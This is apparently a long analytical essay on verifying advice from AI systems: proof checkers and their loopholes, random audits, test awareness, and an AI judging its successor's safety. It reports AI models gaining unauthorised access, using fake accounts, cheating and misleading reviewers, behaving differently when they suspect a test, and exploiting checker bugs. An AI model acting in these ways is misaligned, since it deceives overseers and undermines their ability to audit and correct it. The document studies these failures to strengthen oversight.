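When the client checks only the answer, an expert who doesn't know it does better by guessing. A right guess convinces the client that the expert is competent, and a wrong one shows only the ignorance he would otherwise have admitted. Backus and Little prove that if experts care little about the decision itself, checking their answers never gets them to say "I don't know". A record of right and wrong answers therefore encourages bluffing on the questions where admitting ignorance would be useful.

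When the client checks whether the question was answerable, a competent expert knows that the check will excuse him if he admits ignorance and expose him if he guesses. With these numbers, even an incompetent expert does better to admit that he doesn't know. If more than a third of questions were answerable, some incompetent experts would guess. If half were answerable, incompetent experts would guess half the time, but competent experts would still be honest.

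The board can use this without learning whether the dam is sound. It could ask an independent engineer whether anyone could settle the question from these inspection records, and tell the adviser in advance that it will do so. It could also include questions it knows are unanswerable, much as Apollo Research did when it gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task.

This remedy is meant for advisers that bluff to look competent, and it does little about one that is paid to say "sound". It may also give the wrong result if the adviser is more capable than the reviewer. An adviser that inferred from tiny changes in seepage that the core was eroding might be the only one able to answer the question. The engineer would declare the question unanswerable and mistake the adviser's honest answer, "weak", for a bluff.

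### When the check is complete

All these methods leave some doubt because the expected evidence can appear even when the claim is false. The best consequence to look for is one that almost never occurs unless the claim is true. Machine-checked proof in mathematics comes closest. Lean is a programming language in which authors can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a small program, the *kernel*, to verify every step.

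Suppose a client thinks a theorem is 50 percent likely to be true, and its adviser can find an acceptable proof for half of all true theorems. If the checker would wrongly accept a proof of a false theorem only once in 10,000 attempts, one accepted proof raises the client's belief to 99.98 percent. This holds whatever the adviser's honesty or record, so the client could accept a proof even from the enemy in Sobel's model.

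On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, a model can produce proofs far faster than mathematicians can read them. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

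OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code, which is consistent with the checking having helped but is only weak evidence that it did. A single error led to all three withdrawals, and even if Lean code had no effect, there was a 55 percent chance that the error would fall among the manuscripts without it.

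A long record of accepted proofs, like the company's twenty right answers, shows ability but gives little reason to trust the same system's unproved claims. A strategic adviser would also avoid submitting false proofs, because the kernel would reject them.

### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean's kernel verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A straightforward way of writing this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

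In that case the mistake makes the theorem unprovable, so somebody would notice. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version replaced an exact equation with a subtraction, and Lean returns 0 when it subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one. The pair 3 and 3 therefore counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran accepted the proof, although the pair adds up to the target in only one of the 999,998 cases tested.

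A mismatch between a paper's main result and its Lean code can mislead readers even if nobody intends it. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean hasn't confirmed the main result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the main theorem" would be wrong about one time in eight.

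The same gap appeared in December, when Lean accepted OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The disproof rests on a single counterexample, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The six accompanying manuscripts also conclude that infinitely many such spaces exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accepted proof covers only the one counterexample.

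A specialist can often read the formal statement quickly, but not always. Axiom, an AI company, has produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the theorem's statement. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable if errors are accidental, since a random mistake would probably make the theorem false, but it doesn't protect against an adviser that chose its definitions to make the proof work.

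Lean's acceptance of a proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The model returned a correct proof, using the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers found subtler differences between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI proved that solutions can break down in finite time, but one estimate in OpenAI's paper requires control of four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. The theorem still holds, but a mathematician who wanted to reuse the paper's stronger estimate would have to check it separately.

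### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past a week-old version of an independently written checker, because that version had a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the fault.

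So the error rate of one in 10,000 in the earlier example is too low if the adviser is looking for bugs. An AI system that can find proofs nobody else can find may also be able to find flaws in the checker that nobody else has noticed. Using several checkers makes this harder. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so relying on it still requires some trust in the official kernel.

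The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. In its strictest procedure, the client writes the theorem's formal statement in a trusted environment, and the adviser supplies only the proof. A separate tool runs the adviser's code in isolation, confirms that it proves the requested theorem, and can recheck the proof with more than one kernel. The client must still write the statement correctly and trust the tools and Lean's logic.

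The water company could also ask for a machine-checked proof, but only about a mathematical model of its dam. Lean could verify that an embankment with a given strength and permeability would survive a given series of floods, but not that the real core has that strength. The proof would still be useful because it would replace one large claim with a list of assumptions, some of which staff could check by measurement. A strategic adviser would hide its lie in an assumption that staff couldn't check.

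## Auditing a few hard claims at random

Some claims are uncheckable only because there are too many of them. Suppose the water company asks its adviser which of thirty buried pipes are sound. Digging up one pipe to find out costs $20,000, so checking all thirty would cost $600,000. The company can instead wait for the adviser's answers, then pick a few pipes at random and dig those up. The adviser can't tell in advance which answers will be checked, so every lie is equally likely to be caught.

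### How often to audit

Suppose the adviser's developer gains $3,000 whenever the adviser calls a rotten pipe sound, and its contract makes it pay $9,000 for each such lie that the company exposes. If staff audit a share a of the answers, a lie gains $3,000 and costs a × $9,000 on average. It stops paying once a reaches one third, which means digging up ten pipes. In general, if exposure costs the adviser L, a lie with temptation g does not pay once

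a ≥ g/L

This is the same honesty condition, but the company now chooses the probability of detection. If staff check an answer before the company acts on it, there is no gain from a lie they catch, so the required audit rate falls to g/(g + L), or one quarter.

Audits can also miss lies. If an audit exposes a lie with probability c, the required rate rises to g/(cL).

| Chance that an audit exposes a lie | Audit rate needed | Pipes to dig up | Cost |
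|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10 | $200,000 |
| 2/3 | 50% | 15 | $300,000 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 20 | $400,000 |
| 1/3 | 100% | 30 | $600,000 |
| Less than 1/3 | No rate is enough | – | – |

Whether the required audit rate is worth paying for depends on how much the lies would cost the company. Suppose six of the pipes are rotten, each would do $100,000 of damage if left in the ground, and the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its adviser is strategic. Lies then cost it $300,000 on average, so deterring them is worthwhile only if an audit exposes a lie more than two thirds of the time. Digging up fewer pipes wouldn't help, because each dig would cost $20,000 and prevent at most $10,000 of damage on average.

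A cheaper audit may do better. If a $5,000 camera inspection exposes half of all lies, the company can inspect twenty pipes for $100,000, half the cost of digging up ten. But a $1,000 look at the surface that exposed one lie in ten would deter nothing, even if staff did it for every pipe.

The company could also raise the penalty, L, if the developer can pay it. Doubling L halves the required audit rate. The penalty has to apply to each exposed lie, because a developer that risked only its contract would lose it once, however many lies came out. The company can't tell a lie from an honest mistake by digging, so the developer will pay for both and will probably raise its price.

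Funding for an audit is also hard to defend when the audit works. If it deters every lie, staff dig up ten pipes a year and find nothing wrong, and somebody will propose digging up five. The adviser can foresee this. People who test AI systems already face such pressure. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are rising and that some testers get far less time with models before release.

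Auditors can sample only from the records they know about. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that turned up in August and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Random sampling would have been a poor way to find these incidents. If each appeared in a single transcript, a random tenth of the transcripts would have missed all four about two thirds of the time.

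### Whether to announce what will be audited

Announcing which claims will be audited sometimes works better than keeping the choice secret. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares a school test with police who try to stop drivers from speeding. If there are enough police, hiding them slows drivers on every road. With too few, drivers accept the small risk of a fine and speed everywhere, so the police should announce where they are to slow traffic on at least those roads. Lazear similarly recommends announcing exactly what the test requires for students who find learning hard.

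The same reasoning applies to the thirty pipes. Suppose digging always exposes a lie, and the adviser is tempted to lie about every pipe but tells the truth when the audit rate is at least one third.

| Pipes the company can dig up | Honest answers if it hides its choice | Honest answers if it announces its choice | Honest answers if it announces a group and hides its choice within it |
|---|---|---|---|
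| 12 | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The last column combines the two approaches. With six digs, the company announces that it will choose them from eighteen named pipes, so each has a one-in-three chance of an audit. It audits none of the other twelve. Police do something similar when they concentrate their patrols for a limited time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that such crackdowns can be part of the best strategy, and find support in Belgian traffic data.

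Lazear's argument for announcing what will be checked is weaker for advice than for roads or schools. Slower traffic on a patrolled road is a benefit in itself, and so is a student's knowledge of the tested chapters. But an honest answer about a pipe that staff will dig up anyway tells the company almost nothing new. Announcing the exact pipes helps mainly when the audit comes too late to change the decision, or when the problem is effort rather than honesty. An adviser with limited computing power, like the engineer in the multitask model, will put its time where it expects a check, so the company might as well direct that time to the pipes under the hospital. Announcing a group of pipes is more useful, because it also produces honest answers about twelve pipes that nobody digs up.

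### Checking one of several claims

So far the company has chosen which pipes to audit without regard to the adviser's answers. It could save money by auditing only pipes the adviser calls sound, because the adviser gains from lying only when it calls a rotten pipe sound. If an honest adviser would call 24 pipes sound, the company can audit a third of those answers with eight digs.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study how a listener can best use a speaker's claims to choose what to check. The speaker wants the listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one. A lie carries no penalty beyond rejection, so the listener can't deter lying the way the water company does.

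Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, turned this into a card game. The speaker gets two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and makes a claim about both. The listener sees one card and should accept only if the two add up to at least 11. One optimal rule is to check the card that the speaker says is higher and accept if it is 7 or more. When the higher card is a 7, seven of the thirteen possible hands add up to at least 11, compared with only three of eleven when it is a 6.

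The listener asks the speaker for his best evidence, holds it to a high standard and ignores whatever he says about his other card. With this rule, she makes the right decision 81 percent of the time against a speaker who always lies as effectively as he can. If she instead checks a card at random and accepts any claim of a good hand when that card matches the claim, she is right only 73 percent of the time, because almost every speaker with a bad hand can tell the truth about one card, inflate the other and hope that she checks the one he described truthfully.

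Burdea and colleagues had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play thirty rounds each. In half the sessions the listener chose which card to check, and in the other half the speaker chose which card to show. Speakers reported fewer than a fifth of bad hands truthfully in either version. Using the claims that speakers made when listeners did the choosing, the researchers calculated how well various rules would have done:

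| Listener's rule | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Always reject | 56% |
| Check at random, accept a 6 or more | 75% |
| Check at random, accept a good hand if the card matches the claim | 79% |
| Check the higher claim, accept a good hand if the card matches | 83% |
| The same, but only if the card is also 7 or more | 85% |
| What listeners actually did | 78% |

When listeners chose which claim to check, they picked the higher one only 65 percent of the time, so they gave up some of the benefit. When speakers chose, they showed their higher card 96 percent of the time, and listeners made the right decision in 77 percent of rounds. That was not statistically different from the 78 percent when listeners chose, which fits a later theoretical result of Glazer and Rubinstein that the listener loses nothing by letting the speaker choose. But each version had only eight independent groups of players,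 so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

The water company could apply this to a report claiming that a dam has both a sound core and an adequate spillway, if staff had time to test only one. Letting the adviser choose which to test might do little harm, as long as the board demanded strong evidence and knew how often such evidence could be found for a bad dam. But in the card game the listener could have seen either card. If nobody can test the core in time, the adviser will offer the spillway whether or not the core is sound, and the board will learn nothing about the core from that choice.

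### When the adviser recognises a test

AI developers rely heavily on staged tests, in which they invent a situation and watch what the model does. Such a test is like an audit only if the model can't tell it from real work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a staged test on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

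Anthropic came closer to measuring whether the model acts on the possibility of a test, rather than just considering it, by examining its internal activity during automated audits. According to the results quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't state the size or direction of these effects. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, but it might also behave worse because it thinks no real person will suffer.

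Developers accept that a model's awareness of being tested makes their tests less informative. Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe." The company asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but a test that the model recognises can't show whether it does. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

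The awareness does more damage if the model rarely suspects a test during real work. Suppose one in three of the adviser's questions is a staged test, which is the rate that deters a temptation of 3 when L is 9. If the adviser suspects a test in 96 percent of tests but only 5 percent of real questions, a question that arouses no suspicion has a 2 percent chance of being a test. On those questions, the tests no longer deter it from lying for any gain above about 0.19. If it also suspects a test in 95 percent of real questions, its suspicion barely helps it identify tests, and they deter it nearly as well as before. AISI's 96 percent is compatible with either case.

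*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. Good behaviour in such a test is much weaker evidence of alignment, because a strategic model would also behave well if it suspected it was being tested.

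The company can avoid much of this by auditing real answers, chosen at random after the adviser has given them. The adviser can't tell from a question about a real pipe whether the answer will be audited, because the draw hasn't happened yet. The adviser may still know that the company never audits certain kinds of question, so every kind that matters needs some chance of being drawn.

### Claims that no audit reaches

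A random audit can work for the large dam, even though the board votes next month and drilling takes a year. The board could vote first, then hold a public draw to decide whether to drill. In the earlier example, the developer would gain $100,000 from a lie about the dam and stood to lose future business worth $450,000 if caught. A year's delay reduces that expected loss by a tenth, so the chance of drilling must be about one in four to deter the lie. If drilling would expose a lie only half the time, the chance must be about one in two. The board must then pay for the drilling if the draw requires it, although by then it has already voted and would rather save the money.

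Auditors can't check a claim, however many they audit, if the evidence is gone, as with the mechanic's diagnosis of the old brake shoes, or if the only way to test it is to act on the advice. They also can't settle fuzzy questions that are hard to supervise, or find a fault in the dam that hasn't developed yet.

Audits also don't deter an adviser who has too little to lose. Garbo could have sent his message about the Pas de Calais even if he had known that the Germans would check every word of it in August.

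## A worked case: an AI's report that its successor is safe

An AI developer has a model, Agent N, that writes most of its code, runs its experiments and proves theorems. Staff have checked thousands of these results over the past year, and nearly all were right. The developer has now trained a more capable model, Agent N+1, and asks several copies of Agent N whether it is safe to deploy. They return ten studies and a long report concluding that Agent N+1 is safe to deploy. Agent N is the adviser, and the developer is the principal.

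The developer can rerun the code and the experiments, but it can't check the conclusion, because the only direct test is to deploy Agent N+1. Suppose deployment would bring in $2 billion and an unsafe system would do $1 trillion of damage. The developer should then deploy only if the chance that Agent N+1 is unsafe is below about 0.2 percent.

### A chain of systems

Bowkis and colleagues describe the kind of plan that would lead to such a report. People and Agent N do alignment research together, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They combine the results in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2, and so on. The AI systems do more of the work at each step,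 until people only review it.

The main argument for this plan is speed. Carlsmith worries that AI will greatly speed up the development of more capable AI. If safety research still depends on scarce, slow human researchers, they probably won't have enough time.

The plan needs a first system that isn't scheming. Small risks also add up along the chain. If each deployment has a 1 percent chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in ten deployments is almost 10 percent. After a mistake, an unsafe system helps assess its own successor.

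### How the report could be wrong without a lie

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the report could be badly wrong even if every copy of Agent N is trying to help. Because deployment is the only direct test, researchers have to measure proxies, such as the successor's answers on honesty tests, signals from probes of its internal activity, or the behaviour of weaker models. Judging what these results imply about the real system and combining them into one probability are both fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

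Work that looks checkable can contain similar judgements. An agent that builds a test for scheming must choose which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does. It might also name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Staff who reran the code would still get the same numbers. Reviewers may not think to look for this naming mistake, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it.

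Training on human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents also produce more work than reviewers can read closely. Once agents design the measurements too, a flaw in one measurement affects all the later research that tries to improve the score. In physics, later experiments would usually expose such errors, but here they may not be exposed until deployment.

Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen. Their examples from current systems are errors that people caught, so these show that AI research contains mistakes but not how many go unnoticed.

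### Ten studies and one assumption

Even if each study is sound, the developer can make a mistake in combining them. Suppose a safe system would pass all ten studies and an unsafe one would pass any given study with probability one third. Each pass favours safety by three to one. If the developer starts at even odds and the studies are independent, ten passes give odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, that Agent N+1 is safe. The chance that it is unsafe is about 0.002 percent, far below the developer's limit.

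But the studies may all rest on one assumption. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers rely on the same theory of what drives an AI agent's behaviour. If an unsafe system passes one study because the theory is wrong, it may pass the other nine for the same reason. In the extreme case, ten passes give the developer no more evidence than one. The odds that Agent N+1 is safe are then 3 to 1, so there is a 25 percent chance that it is unsafe.

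The truth probably lies between these extremes. Let s be the chance that an unsafe system would pass every study because of a shared flaw. If there is no such flaw, the studies are independent, and an unsafe system passes each one with probability r. To keep the weight of a single study at three to one, r must equal (1/3 − s)/(1 − s). After n passes,

odds of safety = 1 / (s + (1 − s)rⁿ)

| Chance s of a shared flaw | Odds after one study | After three | After ten | Chance of an unsafe system after ten |
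|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 3 to 1 | 26 to 1 | 984 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3 to 1 | 22 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 10% | 3 to 1 | 8.6 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 33% | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |

The odds can't exceed 1/s, however many studies Agent N adds. The developer would need s to be under about 0.2 percent to get below its limit. The ten passes can't confirm that s is that low, because a safe system would pass all ten whatever s was.

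Studies can share flaws because the copies of Agent N share their weights and training, because the human reviewers share biases, or because the researchers all use the same methods. Some of these links are obvious, but others are hard to find even by comparing studies two at a time. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but knowing any two lets you work out the third.

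The developer could ask Agent N to pick the few studies that matter most, but the developer would then have to trust Agent N's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could write a small set of new studies, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could read this smaller set more carefully. But a flaw that affected all the original studies could easily carry over, since the new ones would score well by reproducing the original conclusions.

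### Starting with research that experiments can test

Carlsmith is more hopeful. The immediate goal is research that matches the best human experts' work, which should be much easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. Carlsmith would first automate the research that people can test by experiment, then use a great deal of it to improve how people evaluate the rest.

A developer can evaluate the work itself or the process that produced it, and most judgements do both. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such an alibi. If Bob were superintelligent, he could invent it easily. So the harder it is to judge Agent N's report directly, the more the developer needs to know about Agent N.

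Experiments could improve both kinds of evaluation. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people do better. They could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reach the right answers. They could also study how a system's behaviour changes across a huge range of situations, far faster than psychologists can study people.

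Bowkis and colleagues recommend some similar experiments, including one in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another tries to find them. They disagree with Carlsmith mostly about how much such work would establish. They point out that training on a measurable substitute for honesty is no better than the tests of honesty behind it. Carlsmith accepts that any safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk, but is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first expert-level systems.

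The developer can also make good use of automated research to find reasons not to deploy, even if it can't rely on the same research to rule them out. If Agent N points out that two studies share an assumption, staff can read both studies to confirm it, but if it reports that nothing is missing, they have nothing to check.

Scheming would make evaluation even harder. A scheming AI could produce work designed to fool reviewers for years, or withhold good research it could do. Carlsmith considers using such a system only for work that people can check very thoroughly, and calls even that scary.

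### When to hand the work over

At some point the agents may produce so much research that human approval means little. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and either can happen without the other. If the developer's board votes on deployment but nobody can judge Agent N's report, the board still makes the decision but has handed over trust to Agent N.

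Handing the research over to an AI system improves safety if the system is better at the work than the people it replaces and at least as trustworthy. It doesn't have to be perfect, because those people also make mistakes, leak secrets and seek approval from their colleagues. The developer can test the system's ability by leaving a year of safety research out of its training and seeing whether it rediscovers the results.

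Trustworthiness is harder to test because the delegated work may be unlike anything the developer has observed. A system that isn't faking good behaviour is unlikely to change suddenly when the work begins. Copies could also watch one another for gradual changes and devise harder tests as their work gets harder. But these checks fail if the copies all go wrong in the same way. A bad argument that persuades one copy may persuade the others, while a human colleague might have noticed the problem.

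Carlsmith discusses a more basic objection, that an AI able to do serious science as well as the best people would also start to reflect on what it really wants, find that its aims differ from ours, and begin to scheme. On this view, any system good enough to take over the research would already be too dangerous to trust with it.

Carlsmith replies that this is a strong prediction about how little science a system can do without scheming, and that researchers have practical ways to look for scheming and try to prevent it. If they succeed with the first system of this kind, it can help them with the next. This answers the claim that the plan is hopeless, but the developer still needs evidence that Agent N isn't scheming, and its record on code and proofs doesn't provide that.

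A developer need not hand everything over at once. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers deferring to AI systems on some tasks while people keep control of others. It also advises against full deference to systems much more capable than the work requires. The developer could let Agent N run the experiments and still have people decide what the results mean.

### What automated researchers have done

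AI agents already do some alignment research. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that in seven days two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability. After five more days the agents had closed 97 percent of it, at a cost of about $18,000. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains on this measured problem disappeared in production.

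The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, worked on a wider range of problems. For each of the ten alignment failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about thirty minutes of training per attempt. A separate program scored the results on three to five public tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, also list the tests that the agents never saw:

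| Failure | Behaviour that counted as a failure | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user disagrees | Users who keep pressing a false premise |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request disguised by a trick | A new family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in data | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Covert or harmful acts for needless advantage | New games |
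| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | Different reasons to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape a text about them | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Misusing personal information | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the real goal | Text adventures that set points against ethics |
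| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so a model that went from 40 to 70 percent scored one half. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. This made it harder for agents to neglect one test in favour of another.

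The best methods improved behaviour on all ten unseen tests. On the seven failures for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour for each agent. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck.

A second check would reject any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Every method passed, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check used too few questions to distinguish drops of that size from chance. A reader who saw only the pass results would not have known that the scores fell.

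Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the reviewer and the final judge of suspected cheating, so the 2.4 percent leaves out any trick that Claude doesn't recognise.

An early experiment resembled one link in the chain. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65 percent on simulated audits, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 percent. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the scores cover only the ten chosen failures. Sonnet 5 had to improve those scores, whereas Agent N has to judge whether good scores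 mean that its successor is safe.

### The completed assessment

The developer can estimate the effect of shared flaws directly. It trains 20 deliberately unsafe models in different ways and runs the same ten studies on each, without telling the copies of Agent N which models they are testing. If two of the 20 pass all ten studies, an unsafe system passes about 10 percent of the time, so Agent N+1's clean result favours safety by only about 10 to 1.

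Even if none of the 20 had passed, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To support the developer's limit of 0.2 percent, the studies would have to catch every one of about 1,500 unsafe models. Those models would also have to be unsafe in the ways that Agent N+1 might be.

Agent N's report contains 600 measurements, 20 proofs and 80 judgements about what the results mean.

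| Question | What the developer finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts can staff check? | They can rerun the measurements and verify the proofs, but not confirm the judgements or the conclusion | Checked parts can stand without trust in Agent N |
| What does the record show? | Thousands of right answers where staff would have caught a wrong one | Agent N is able, but a strategic system would probably have the same record |
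| What could Agent N lose? | Its successor will replace it before a lie could come out | The cap on stakes is $0, unless Agent N is known to care about its successors' reputation |
| Which consequences can staff test? | Agent N forecasts how often Agent N+1 will cheat on 2,000 new tasks | A bad forecast counts against the report; a good one is weak evidence if an unsafe system would behave well in tests |
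| Which audits can the developer afford? | For $800,000, outside experts examine 40 judgements drawn at random and find no errors | Up to four of the 80 could still be wrong, plus any that the experts can't recognise |
| How much do the ten studies prove together? | Two of 20 unsafe models pass them all | The chance that Agent N+1 is unsafe is about 9 percent |
| What should the developer decide? | The risk is about 45 times the limit | Don't deploy generally; allow limited use on checkable work |

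The audits can find mistakes but not deter lies. Limited use makes sense only if the developer can limit the damage. If the developer would earn $50 million from letting Agent N+1 work in an isolated system, with staff checking the results, a 9 percent risk is worth taking only if the worst possible loss is below about $550 million. The developer would have to establish that limit without relying on either agent's word.

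More studies that share the old flaw wouldn't change the decision. Four new studies that each favoured safety by three to one, and were independent of the first ten and of one another, would raise the odds from 10 to 1 to 810 to 1. The risk would then be about 0.12 percent, which is low enough to deploy. But the developer would need reasons that didn't come from Agent N to believe the studies were independent.
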